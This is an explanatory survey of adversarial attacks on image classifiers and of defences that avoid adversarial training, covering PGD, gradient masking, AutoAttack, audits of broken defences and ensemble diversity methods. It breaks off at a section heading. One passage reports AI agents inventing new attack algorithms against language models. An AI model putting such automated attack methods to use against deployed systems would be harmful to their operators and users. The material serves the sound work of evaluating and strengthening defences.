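# Adversarial robustness without adversarial training: ensemble and generative defences and what they cost

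## What are adversarial examples, and what does adversarial training do about them?

An image classifier, which today is nearly always a neural network, takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Usually a person would not notice the change. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in 2013, and nobody has yet eliminated it. The standard remedy is adversarial training, which means training the network on new adversarial examples generated as it learns. The top models on the main public leaderboard all use it. But it is slow and has side effects, so much research tries to get the same protection another way.

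Most experiments use one of three collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 has colour images in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, with about 150,000 numbers per image at the usual resolution.

A network with ordinary training has almost no resistance to adversarial attacks. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) attacked a ResNet-18, a small and common design, that had been trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10. It classified 94.36% of the unaltered test images correctly. When the attack could change every pixel value by 1/255, one level on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale, accuracy fell to 49.09%. It fell to 4.86% at two levels and to zero at four.

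### Threat models and budgets

Let x be an image, y its correct label and δ a change to the image. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if the classifier gives it a label other than y and the size of δ is at most ε, the perturbation budget. A threat model specifies which changes the attacker may make, how large they may be, and what the attacker knows about the classifier.

There are two common ways to measure the size of δ, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes. The usual budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ for both CIFAR sets, 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10. Each CIFAR-10 budget allows some changes that the other rules out. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, well over the ℓ2 budget, while changing a single value by 0.5, half its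 range, stays within the ℓ2 budget but far exceeds the ℓ∞ one.

Attacks differ in what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only query the model and see its outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker creates adversarial examples using one model and then tries them on another.

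Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines true robust accuracy as the share of test images for which no successful δ exists within the budget. Nobody can search all the possible changes to an image's 3,072 numbers, so researchers run strong attacks and count the images the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because a better attack may exist. Researchers usually use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, but even it can overstate robustness when a defence masks its gradients.

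### Why small changes add up

Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs with a weighted sum of the pixel values, s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_Dx_D, and answers "cat" when s is above zero. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget wants s as low as possible. Each value can move by ε independently of the rest, so the best plan is to lower it where the weight is positive and raise it where the weight is negative. Every pixel value then pulls the score the same way, and the total shift is

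ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_D|).

With 3,072 values, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, this comes to 8/255 × 30.72, or about 0.96. An image that scored 0.9 for "cat" is now classified as a dog, though no value moved by more than about 3% of its range. The attack works because it uses the sign of each weight to move every value in the direction that lowers the score. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If every weight has size 0.01, moving each value up or down by 8/255 at random typically shifts the score by about 0.017.

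Over a short distance, a deep network often behaves roughly like a weighted sum, with the gradient in place of the weights. This is one of several explanations, and Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric one. They generated images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigns with high confidence to a given class, and estimated that these vary in about 3,060 of 3,072 directions. Natural photographs of a class vary in about 20 at most. If nearly every direction in image space leads into the network's "cat" region, every picture of a dog lies close to it. Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions were more robust. This correlation does not show which causes which, but it fits the arithmetic above.

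### From one gradient step to many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014, applies the linear argument directly. The attacker runs the image through the network and computes the loss L, a number that is large when the correct label gets a low probability. Training would use the gradient of L to adjust the weights. The attacker instead takes the gradient with respect to the pixels, keeps only its signs, and moves every value by the full budget:

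x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

One long step is accurate only as far as the network stays close to linear. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones and looks again at the gradient after each:

1. Choose a random starting change δ within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ, and move every value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project back: wherever an entry of δ exceeds ε in either direction, cut it to ε, and keep every pixel value within the valid range.
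4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Under an ℓ2 budget, the projection instead shrinks all of δ until its length is ε. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) trains with a typical setting of ten steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. Four steps in one direction would reach the edge of the budget from zero, and the other six let individual pixels reverse direction when the gradient does.

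### Training on the attack

Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. With θ for the network's weights, the objective is

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

The inner maximisation finds the worst change to each training image for the current network. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on those worst cases. In practice, each round runs PGD on a batch of images, updates the weights using the attacked images, and then discards those images because the new weights have different weak points. Many current recipes also use the TRADES loss, which adds a term for ordinary accuracy to balance it with robustness.

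PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so training with it does not guarantee that the finished network is robust. Robustness also depends on how good the approximation is. FGSM needs less computation for this step, but Amini and colleagues note that networks trained on it are not robust to more complex attacks.

Adversarial training still has a large effect. The same ResNet-18 that scored zero at 4/255 gets 49.12% accuracy under attack at 8/255 after adversarial training with ten-step PGD, but its clean accuracy drops from 94.36% to 84.59%. At 16/255, twice the perturbation limit used in training, its accuracy under attack is 11.97%.

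### How robust the best models are

The website RobustBench, described in *RobustBench: a standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, is the main leaderboard and ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In late 2020, the CIFAR-10 network that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had published with their PGD training method scored 44.04%, and the leader scored 65.87%. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% in 2024 by working out how large a network and how much synthetic training data to use for a given amount of computing. Later that year, Amini and colleagues raised the same network's accuracy to 75.28%. That was still the top entry when Bunzel surveyed the leaderboard in July 2026 for *VanillaBench* (2026), and the newest model listed dated from 2024.

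*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026), which is not on the leaderboard, adds a second training signal that pulls the classifier's internal features towards those of an image generator. Its best results are below the records, but its best CIFAR-10 classifier has higher clean accuracy than the 73.71% network and was trained on a sixth as many distinct synthetic images.

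| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Leaderboard record, with MeanSparse | Same network without MeanSparse | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28% (clean 93.6%) | 73.71% (clean 93.68%) | 72.03% (clean 95.13%) |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.78% (clean 75.13%) | 42.67% (clean 75.22%) | 37.43% (clean 69.95%) |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% (clean 78.80%) | 59.56% (clean 78.92%) | 56.42% (clean 76.30%) |

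The records call for some caution. MeanSparse modifies a finished, adversarially trained network by replacing internal features that are close to their average value with that average, which blocks small variations that an attacker could use. It also sets the gradient to zero there, and Amini and colleagues acknowledge that this masks the gradient. They tested an attack adapted to the mechanism, and most of the gain remained. On a ResNet-18, robust accuracy rose from 51.56% without MeanSparse to 53.89% with it under ordinary PGD and 53.56% under the adapted attack. But they ran that test only on this small network, not on any record holder. For CIFAR-10, 73.71% is probably the safer figure to compare an alternative with.

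A robust accuracy of 100% is also the wrong target. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to hundreds of training runs and predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, however much computing power is used. They then had three members of their own team label the 2,629 attacked images that beat their best network. If we assume the three would label every other test image correctly, their average accuracy is 90.46%. The attack had altered 727 of the images so much that they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Three people are a small sample, but a budget of 8/255 evidently does sometimes change what such a small image shows.

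### Why people look for alternatives

The most obvious complaint about adversarial training is how much computation it takes. Every training step needs a complete attack first, and according to Bartoldson and colleagues, an iteration with ten PGD steps takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design. On average, the robust models' clean accuracy was lower by 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10 (under the ℓ∞ budget), 17.47 on CIFAR-100 and 8.52 on ImageNet. About half of these comparisons use a related design because nobody has published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 drop shrinks to 13.96 points and the CIFAR-10 drop hardly changes.

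A common explanation for the lost accuracy is that the network has to give the same answer throughout a small region around every training image, which forces a more complicated boundary between the classes. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found some support for this. It identified the CIFAR-10 training images whose predicted class an attack could change with a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening the training attack on those images improved clean accuracy and left robustness almost unchanged, while weakening it on the rest badly damaged robustness. Some of the lost accuracy therefore seems to bring no gain in robustness, and better training methods may recover it.

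The last complaint is that adversarial training protects a network much less against attacks it wasn't trained on, which an attacker is free to use. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports that CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks fall to roughly 10% accuracy when the attacker may change any 20 pixels freely, whereas a model trained on attacks of that kind keeps about a third. *Auto-ART* (2026), which tested ten models from the leaderboard under several norms, also reports worst-case failures that testing under a single norm misses.

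### The main ingredients of the alternatives

The networks discussed so far are discriminative classifiers. They map an image directly to p(y | x), the probability of each label given the image, and need to learn only whatever separates the classes in the training data. A generative classifier goes the other way round. For each class it estimates p(x | y), how probable this image would be among images of that class, and then applies Bayes' rule:

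p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / Σ p(x | y′) p(y′), with the sum running over all classes y′.

If all classes are equally common, this means picking the class under which the image is most probable. Ideally, a slightly altered image of a cat is still very improbable under the class "dog", so an attacker would have to change the image a lot to fool the classifier. One drawback is that the classifier has to score the image once for every class.

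An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, or of several parts of one model, most simply by averaging their probabilities. It helps against an attacker only if the members fail on different changes to the input, because a δ that fools all of them also makes the average wrong.

A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise. Training takes a clean image x, draws random noise n, and mixes the two as x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · n, where a_t runs from near 1 (almost no noise) to near 0 (almost all noise). The network predicts n from x_t and the noise level t, and training reduces the squared error of the prediction. The trained network generates new images by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. In a defence, it can clean an input before an ordinary classifier labels it, which is called purification. It can also classify the input itself. Huang and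 colleagues describe methods that add noise to the input, denoise it once under each class label, and choose the class whose result fits best.

### What counts as "without adversarial training"

A defence counts as working without adversarial training if none of its networks learned from attacked images. Training on images with random noise is allowed, because the noise isn't chosen to fool the network. Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of an input, therefore qualifies, as does a purifier in front of an ordinary classifier. An ensemble with one adversarially trained member does not qualify. Neither does MeanSparse, which needs an adversarially trained network to start from. When applied to an ordinary ResNet-18, it left robust accuracy at practically zero for every perturbation budget from 4/255 up.

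Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, also exclude purification, arguing that it merely moves computation from training to prediction. This is a fair point about computation, but adversarial training and purification raise different questions about robustness.

Few alternatives to adversarial training can appear on the RobustBench leaderboard, because it excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation at prediction time. Huang and colleagues explain that these defences are excluded because attacks designed around such mechanisms often break them, and because testing them properly takes more care and resources. Wang and colleagues list defensive distillation, feature squeezing, randomisation and input denoising among the earlier proposals, most of which later failed against adaptive attacks.

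## Why can a defence look robust when it is not?

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit, because a failed attack may have missed an adversarial example within the budget. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, compare a defence to a theorem and its evaluation to a proof. The defence's designers make a claim about every attacker the threat model allows, which one successful attack can refute but failed attacks cannot establish. Some classifiers come with an actual proof, but for most defences the only evidence is that certain attacks failed, and the strength of that evidence depends on how good those attacks were.

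### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist near an input, but the gradient gives an attack such as PGD the wrong direction or none at all. The classifier still makes the same mistakes, but they are harder to find. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can cause this.

A defence can look robust because one of its steps has no usable derivative for an attack to follow. If a defence rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels, a tiny change to the input usually changes nothing, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Gradients can also become unusable by accident. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found a defence that passed its scores through log(exp(y)). Mathematically this returns y unchanged, but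 on a computer it made the gradients numerically unstable. When they removed the step, their attack broke the defence.

Randomness can also mislead attacks that rely on gradients. If a network randomly drops some of its neurons or resizes the image at each prediction, the gradient from one run is right only for that run's random choices. Other defences run a network many times in a loop, for example to clean the image before classifying it. The gradient through the loop is a product of many factors, so it can shrink to almost zero or become extremely large.

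A small example shows how an attack can go the wrong way. Suppose the attacker can change a single pixel value by t brightness levels, with t between −8 and 8. Let m be the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so that the classifier is wrong when m is below zero. Suppose also that

m(t) = 1 − 0.2t + 0.3 sin(2πt).

The margin m falls overall as t increases. The first errors appear at about t = 3.7, less than half the budget away, and m is −0.6 at t = 8. But the sine term adds a ripple, so the slope at t = 0 is −0.2 + 0.6π, or about +1.7, which suggests that m falls to the left. PGD starting from zero with steps of two levels therefore moves to −2, −4, −6 and −8, with the same slope at every stop. It ends at a margin of 2.6, where the classifier favours the right answer more strongly than it did at the start.

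Real defences can have a similar shape. In a k-winners-take-all network, each layer keeps its largest values and sets the rest to zero. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the margin of such a network along a random direction and found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, all within a change of 0.1% to the input. The gradient on one of these stretches contains no information about the next jump.

### How attackers get around it

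For a step without a usable derivative, Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA):

1. Choose a smooth function that gives roughly the same output as the troublesome step.
2. Run the image through the real defence, including the real step, and compute the loss.
3. Work backwards through the network to get the gradient, using the derivative of the smooth function where the real step has none.
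4. Move the image as in PGD, and repeat.

If the preprocessing step only cleans or compresses the image, its output is close to its input, so the attacker can use the identity function as the smooth approximation. The attacker then computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image and applies it to the original. The approximation must replace the preprocessing step only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in the forward pass too, the attack became many times less effective or failed completely. BPDA also tends to need more iterations than PGD because each gradient is slightly wrong.

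BPDA depends on a good approximation, and Tramèr and colleagues warn against using it on functions that are far from smooth. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, for example, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) list the "change nothing" version of BPDA as ineffective against diffusion models that clean images. They instead attack one such model and transfer the result to others.

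Against randomness, the standard tool is expectation over transformation (EoT). The attacker runs the defence n times on the same image, each time with new random choices r₁, …, r_n, and averages the gradients:

∇ₓ E[L(f_r(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇ₓ L(f_{r_i}(x)).

The attack then moves along this average, so each step takes n times as much computation. This is often manageable. Athalye and colleagues needed only ten runs per step against a network that randomly drops neurons. Another defence randomly resizes and pads the image. Its designers had called an attack over many more random choices "computationally impossible", but EoT reduced the defence's accuracy to zero.

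Averaging also helps against a deterministic defence with a jagged loss. In the example above, averaging the slope over all points within half a level of t cancels the ripple exactly and leaves −0.2, which points the right way. Tramèr and colleagues used a similar method against k-winners-take-all networks, averaging 20,000 gradients from noisy copies of the image at every step.

Attackers can also build a smoother stand-in for the defence, attack it with ordinary PGD, and transfer the resulting images to the real model. The stand-in has to be very similar to the real model. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even two networks with the same design but different random starting weights can differ too much, and the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. A failed transfer attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence is robust. For defences with a loop, Athalye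 and colleagues avoid computing the loop's gradient by searching only among images that the loop leaves unchanged. For example, if a defence replaces each input with the closest image that a generative network can produce, the attacker can search among that network's outputs.

A defence can look robust because the gradient of the attack's loss vanishes. Most attacks try to increase the cross-entropy, which is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. Networks compute probabilities from raw scores called logits, and the probability of a class is proportional to e raised to its logit. If there are two classes and the correct one's logit is 3 higher, the wrong class gets a probability of about 5%. Multiplying every logit by 100 changes none of the classifier's decisions, but it reduces the wrong class's probability to about e⁻³⁰⁰, which a computer's usual 32-bit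 numbers store as zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy is then zero, so PGD leaves the input unchanged.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all logits by the same positive number scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the ratio does not change. On a CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% clean accuracy, their attack reduced accuracy to 79.67% when it used cross-entropy and to 41.16% when it used a version of DLR that targets one wrong class at a time.

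The loss also has to measure what the attacker wants. Tramèr and colleagues studied a classifier that has one detector per class and predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score. Its designers had attacked it by increasing the highest score among the wrong classes, but an attack can do that by raising every score equally, which leaves the prediction unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead took each wrong class in turn and raised its score relative to all the others. This reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

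The simplest remedies are more attack steps and more random starts, and evaluations often use too few of either. Tramèr and colleagues note that repeating an attack from new starting points can often lower a defence's measured accuracy by ten percentage points or more. In the one-pixel example, just over half of all random starts lead to the error. But if each of an image's 3,072 values had its own ripple, almost half of them would move the wrong way from any start and cancel most of the progress made by the rest. More restarts would then hardly help, though averaging the gradients still would.

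### AutoAttack

Attacks with many settings are easy to run badly, so Croce and Hein put together AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. It has four parts:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss. APGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at fixed points. If too few recent steps have raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far.
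- APGD on the DLR loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB, which also uses gradients but looks for the smallest change that gives a wrong answer. It too tries nine target classes.
- Square Attack, a black-box random search that uses up to 5,000 queries per image and no gradients.

AutoAttack runs each gradient attack for 100 steps per target, and an image counts as robust only if all four of AutoAttack's component attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein used it to test 49 published models that use no randomness. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 of them.

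They also adapted the attack to test nine randomised models. APGD averaged 20 gradients at each step, as in EoT, and Square Attack accepted a change only if it helped on average over 20 runs. They left out FAB because it stops at the boundary between two classes, where the next random draw can easily undo the error. All nine models did worse than their designers had reported, seven by more than ten points. The "rand" version that researchers now use includes only the two APGD attacks, with 20 gradients per step.

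Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAttackFix*, point out that the released AutoAttack software uses a single run to check whether it has fooled a randomised model. It can therefore accept an image that the model misclassified once by chance but usually gets right. They changed how the software selects examples.

Neither version can adapt to a new mechanism. "Rand" deals with randomness by averaging, but it can't replace a non-differentiable step, choose a new loss for an unusual design, or identify the weakest part of a defence. This is easy to exploit. If Square Attack happens to fail on a weak classifier, adding a step that rounds the scores very finely makes the gradients zero, so all the gradient attacks fail too, even though the classifier is no more robust than before. Tramèr and colleagues state the general point as an informal theorem that, for any attack, someone can build a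 non-robust defence that stops it.

The k-winners-take-all design looked more robust than it was. AutoAttack left one such network with 18.50% robust accuracy, far below the 52.4% its designers reported, and Tramèr and colleagues used averaged gradients to reduce an adversarially trained network of the same design to only 0.16%. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to defences that detect and reject suspicious images, because the attacker then has to fool the detector as well.

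### The audits of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The team's new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, under the threat models the defences' designers had chosen. The two defences whose claims held up were both forms of adversarial training.

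At the time, only about a third of new defences came with an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence. Two years later nearly all did, and Tramèr and colleagues asked whether that had solved the problem. They picked thirteen defences from ICLR and two other major conferences to cover a range of ideas, and reported on every one. Their attacks got around all thirteen, and most of the defences added no robustness. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the designers of the thirteenth did not reply.

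Tramèr and colleagues used well-known techniques to break thirteen peer-reviewed defences, even though almost all of the designers had tried an adaptive attack of their own. The defences were chosen for variety, so they can't give a failure rate for the whole field. Many designers had reused someone else's attack on an earlier defence without asking what had to change. Others had combined so many terms in one loss that the attack could not optimise them together. Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with plain gradient steps on a simple loss and adding a complication only when that fails, because a simple attack is easier to diagnose. They also found that several defences made adversarial training worse. If the attack used in training fails because of masked gradients, the network never sees the examples that would make it robust.

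Athalye and colleagues add two rules for judging a claim of robustness. The adaptive attack has to come after the defence is final, so any change to the defence requires a new attack. A defence also should not be credited for slowing attacks down, because a classifier is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds per image instead of one and still succeeds.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a decade-long cycle in which adaptive attacks break new defences, starting with ten methods for detecting adversarial examples that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded in 2017. "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence from 2024, also lost most of its reported robustness to an adaptive attack.

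### Warning signs

A reader can spot some weak evaluations from the published numbers alone. Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients:

- A black-box or transfer attack beats the white-box attack. A white-box attacker knows strictly more and should do at least as well. One of the 2018 defences kept 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% against examples transferred from another model.
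- Accuracy stays above zero when the budget is unlimited. With a budget of half the brightness range, an attacker can already turn every image into the same uniform grey.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.
- A single-step attack such as FGSM beats an attack with many steps.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.

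The absence of these signs proves little. Athalye and colleagues said the list might not cover every case, but many later papers treated passing it as proof. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that passing the list can't serve as proof, particularly for defences that add random noise inside the network.

Zimmermann and colleagues offer a more direct check, which tests the attack on a problem with a known answer:

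1. Take a test image and create two sets of random variations, one well inside the budget and one exactly at its edge.
2. Keep the whole defended network except its last layer. Train a new last layer to tell the two sets apart, and skip the image if it can't do so perfectly.
3. The new classifier puts the original image in the "inside" class and every edge variation in the other. Each edge variation is therefore an adversarial example, within the budget by construction.
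4. Run the original attack on this classifier and record whether it finds any error.
5. Try a similar number of random changes too. If they succeed about as often as the attack, the result says nothing in the attack's favour.

An attack passes the test if it finds the planted error in at least 95% of the images. Zimmermann and colleagues tested the original attacks on thirteen published defences, and the attacks on eleven of them failed. Earlier work had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and they broke the other two. For one of these two, the original attack had found the planted errors only 4% of the time. The designers' code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and increased the attack from 20 steps to 75, it found every planted error, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most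 1%.

The test also passed two flawed evaluations. In one, the attack worked, but the designers had given it the network's predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected the network's own mistakes. The test can't catch this error because its specially built classifier always starts with the right answer. The test is also designed for networks that end in a linear layer. Zimmermann and colleagues say it may be difficult or impossible to adapt it to generative classifiers, which several alternatives to adversarial training use.

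Current papers report more checks. Habibi and colleagues tested their network, built from coupled oscillators, with AutoAttack's "rand" version, PGD with 10 to 100 steps, Square Attack, examples transferred from a ResNet-50, and random noise. These tests can expose ordinary gradient masking, but all five are general-purpose. The transfer test is also weak because the ResNet-50 has a very different design from the network under attack.

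### Automating the adaptive attack

Adaptive attacks take skilled work, and Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that no automated tool could replace it. They had in mind fixed programs like AutoAttack, whereas an AI agent can read the paper and the code, guess at the weak point and test the guess. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests agents on this task with 75 published defences. In March 2025 the best agent broke only 13% of the "real world" defences, which have ordinary research code, but agents have improved greatly since.

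A year later, *Claudini* (2026) reported that AI agents had invented new attack algorithms against language models that clearly outperformed more than 30 existing ones. The agents repeatedly proposed, tested and revised methods, and the paper argues that every new defence should now be tested against at least this kind of automated search. The agents did much worse without access to a library of earlier attacks. That dependence may be only a small obstacle to attacking image classifiers, since Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences with techniques already in the literature.

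## Does combining several different networks stop attacks?

An ensemble of three networks that decides by majority vote gives a wrong answer only when at least two of them are wrong. If the networks have different weaknesses, a change to the input that fools one may not affect the other two, and perhaps no change within the budget fools a majority. The ensemble could then be robust even though each member is easy to fool alone and none was adversarially trained.

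One obstacle is that adversarial examples often transfer between networks trained on the same data. In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) built adversarial examples against a pair of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks and tried them on another ordinary network, whose accuracy fell from 95% to 26%. Averaging the outputs of two such networks did not help, and the ensemble's accuracy on the same images was 22%. *PARL* (Alam, Datta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates a likely reason. For one picture of a frog, two networks that differed only in their random starting weights had loss gradients pointing in almost the same direction.

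A white-box attacker can attack the whole ensemble without relying on transfer. The average of several networks is itself a network with a gradient, so the attacker can run PGD on it and search directly for a change that fools enough members at once.

### A three-member vote worked by hand

Suppose an ensemble has two classes and three members, and each member scores the correct class 1 higher than the wrong one, giving it a margin of 1. Suppose each member is also linear near the image, and moving the image a distance d in the direction that lowers its margin most lowers that margin by d. If the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, the result depends on the angle between the three members' worst directions. The table shows the three margins after each attack.

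| Angle between any two directions | Attack on member 1 only | Attack along the average gradient | Attack on members 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
| 90° | −0.5, 1, 1 | 0.13, 0.13, 0.13 | −0.06, −0.06, 1 |
| 120° | −0.5, 1.75, 1.75 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 2.5 |

At 0° the members are effectively copies of each other, and the ensemble adds nothing. At 90° an attack on one member has no effect on the others, but the attacker can still win by splitting the budget between members 1 and 2. This lowers each of their margins by 1.5/√2, or about 1.06, and the vote goes two to one for the wrong class. Diversity only raises the distance the attacker needs from 1 to about 1.41.

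Diversity does protect the vote when the three members' directions are 120° apart, the widest angle that three directions can all make with one another. A change that pushes one member towards an error then pushes the other two away from it, and the attacker must move the input a distance of 2 to flip the vote. Three equally strong members can therefore at most double the size of the change needed, as long as they stay close to linear.

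The average-gradient column shows how a diverse ensemble can look more robust than it is. At 90°, this attack directs a third of its effort at a member it doesn't need to fool, and it narrowly fails. At 120°, the three gradients cancel, so the attack leaves the input unchanged. Diversity training can therefore mask gradients even when the networks contain no unusual components.

How the ensemble combines its members also matters. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (Jonas and Evans, 2020) distinguishes three methods: majority voting, averaging the members' scores, and unanimity, where the ensemble rejects any input on which its members disagree. In the 90° case, averaging and unanimity both raise the distance needed for a wrong answer to about 1.73. But under unanimity, an attacker can force a rejection by fooling one member.

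Real ensembles face two further problems. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the members' gradients can be at right angles because they rely on different pixels, and the attacker can then move every pixel by the full amount and fool all three members as easily as one. The 120° arrangement also can't hold everywhere, because networks that recognise the same objects must respond to some of the same changes in the image. If the three gradients always cancelled, no change to the image would alter the average margin, and the ensemble would give a cat and a dog the same score.

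### Ways to make the members differ

Tianyu Pang and colleagues introduced adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) in 2019. It leaves each member's top answer alone and encourages the members to disagree about the remaining classes. As Tramèr and colleagues write it, the training loss is

L = Σ_m CE(f_m(x), y) − α · H(f(x)) − β · Vol²(f₁^∖y, …, f_M^∖y).

The first term is each member m's ordinary cross-entropy. H is the entropy of the combined prediction f, which is higher when the ensemble spreads its probability over more classes. ADP forms f_m^∖y by removing the correct class from member m's probabilities and rescaling the rest to length 1. Vol is the volume these vectors span. For two members, Vol² is the squared sine of the angle between them, so it is large when, for example, one member's second choice for a cat is "dog" and the other's is "frog". But this term only concerns outputs on clean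 images, so it does not control how the outputs change when the image changes.

Gradient alignment loss (GAL) targets the gradients directly. Sanjay Kariyappa and Moinuddin Qureshi proposed it in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019). It adds a penalty to the members' usual loss:

GAL = log Σ_{a<b} exp(cos(∇ₓL_a, ∇ₓL_b)).

The cosine is 1 when two members' gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The most similar pair contributes most to the penalty because of the exponential.

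Alam and colleagues' pairwise adversarially robust loss (PARL) applies the same idea inside the networks. For each early layer, it adds up the gradients of that layer's outputs with respect to the pixels and measures the cosine between each pair of members. The loss is

PARL = γ₁ · Σ_i L_i + γ₂ · Σ_{i<j} R(i, j),

where R(i, j) adds these cosines over the layers and averages them over the training images. Their main version uses the first seven convolution layers, with γ₁ = 1 and γ₂ = 0.5. Using fewer layers gave higher clean accuracy but less resistance to transfer attacks.

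A gradient measured at one image may be a poor guide to the rest of the budget, because the network can curve. *TRS* (2021) therefore combines gradient diversity with smoothness. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, explain that its theory shows low transferability requires both. For members a and b, its smoothness penalty is

max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ of ( ‖∇L_a(x′)‖ + ‖∇L_b(x′)‖ ).

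Training has to search near each image for the point where the gradients are longest, and then shorten them there.

*DVERGE* (2020) targets the ensemble members' weaknesses directly. It takes two training images, say a cat and a ship, and changes the ship image slightly until one member's internal features for it resemble those for the cat. The altered image still shows a ship, and the other members train on it with the label "ship", so they learn to correctly classify an image designed to mislead the first member.

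Two other methods give the networks different tasks or different numerical precision. With error-correcting output codes, each class gets a string of zeros and ones, and each network learns to predict one position. One network might separate cats, ships and frogs from everything else, while another separates a different group. The ensemble picks the class whose string is closest to the outputs. If any two strings differ in at least five places, the ensemble can still pick the right class when two networks are completely wrong. EMPIR uses networks of different precision. Its CIFAR-10 version takes a majority vote among one full-precision network, one with 4-bit weights and 2-bit activations, and one with 2 bits for both.

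ADP, GAL, PARL, output codes and EMPIR don't need attacked images in training. DVERGE does, because each member learns from images optimised against the others, and Dbouk and Shanbhag describe its objective as adversarial training. TRS is borderline because it searches for points where the loss is steep instead of for mistakes, but the search closely resembles the inner maximisation of adversarial training and adds similar computation.

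### What stronger attacks left

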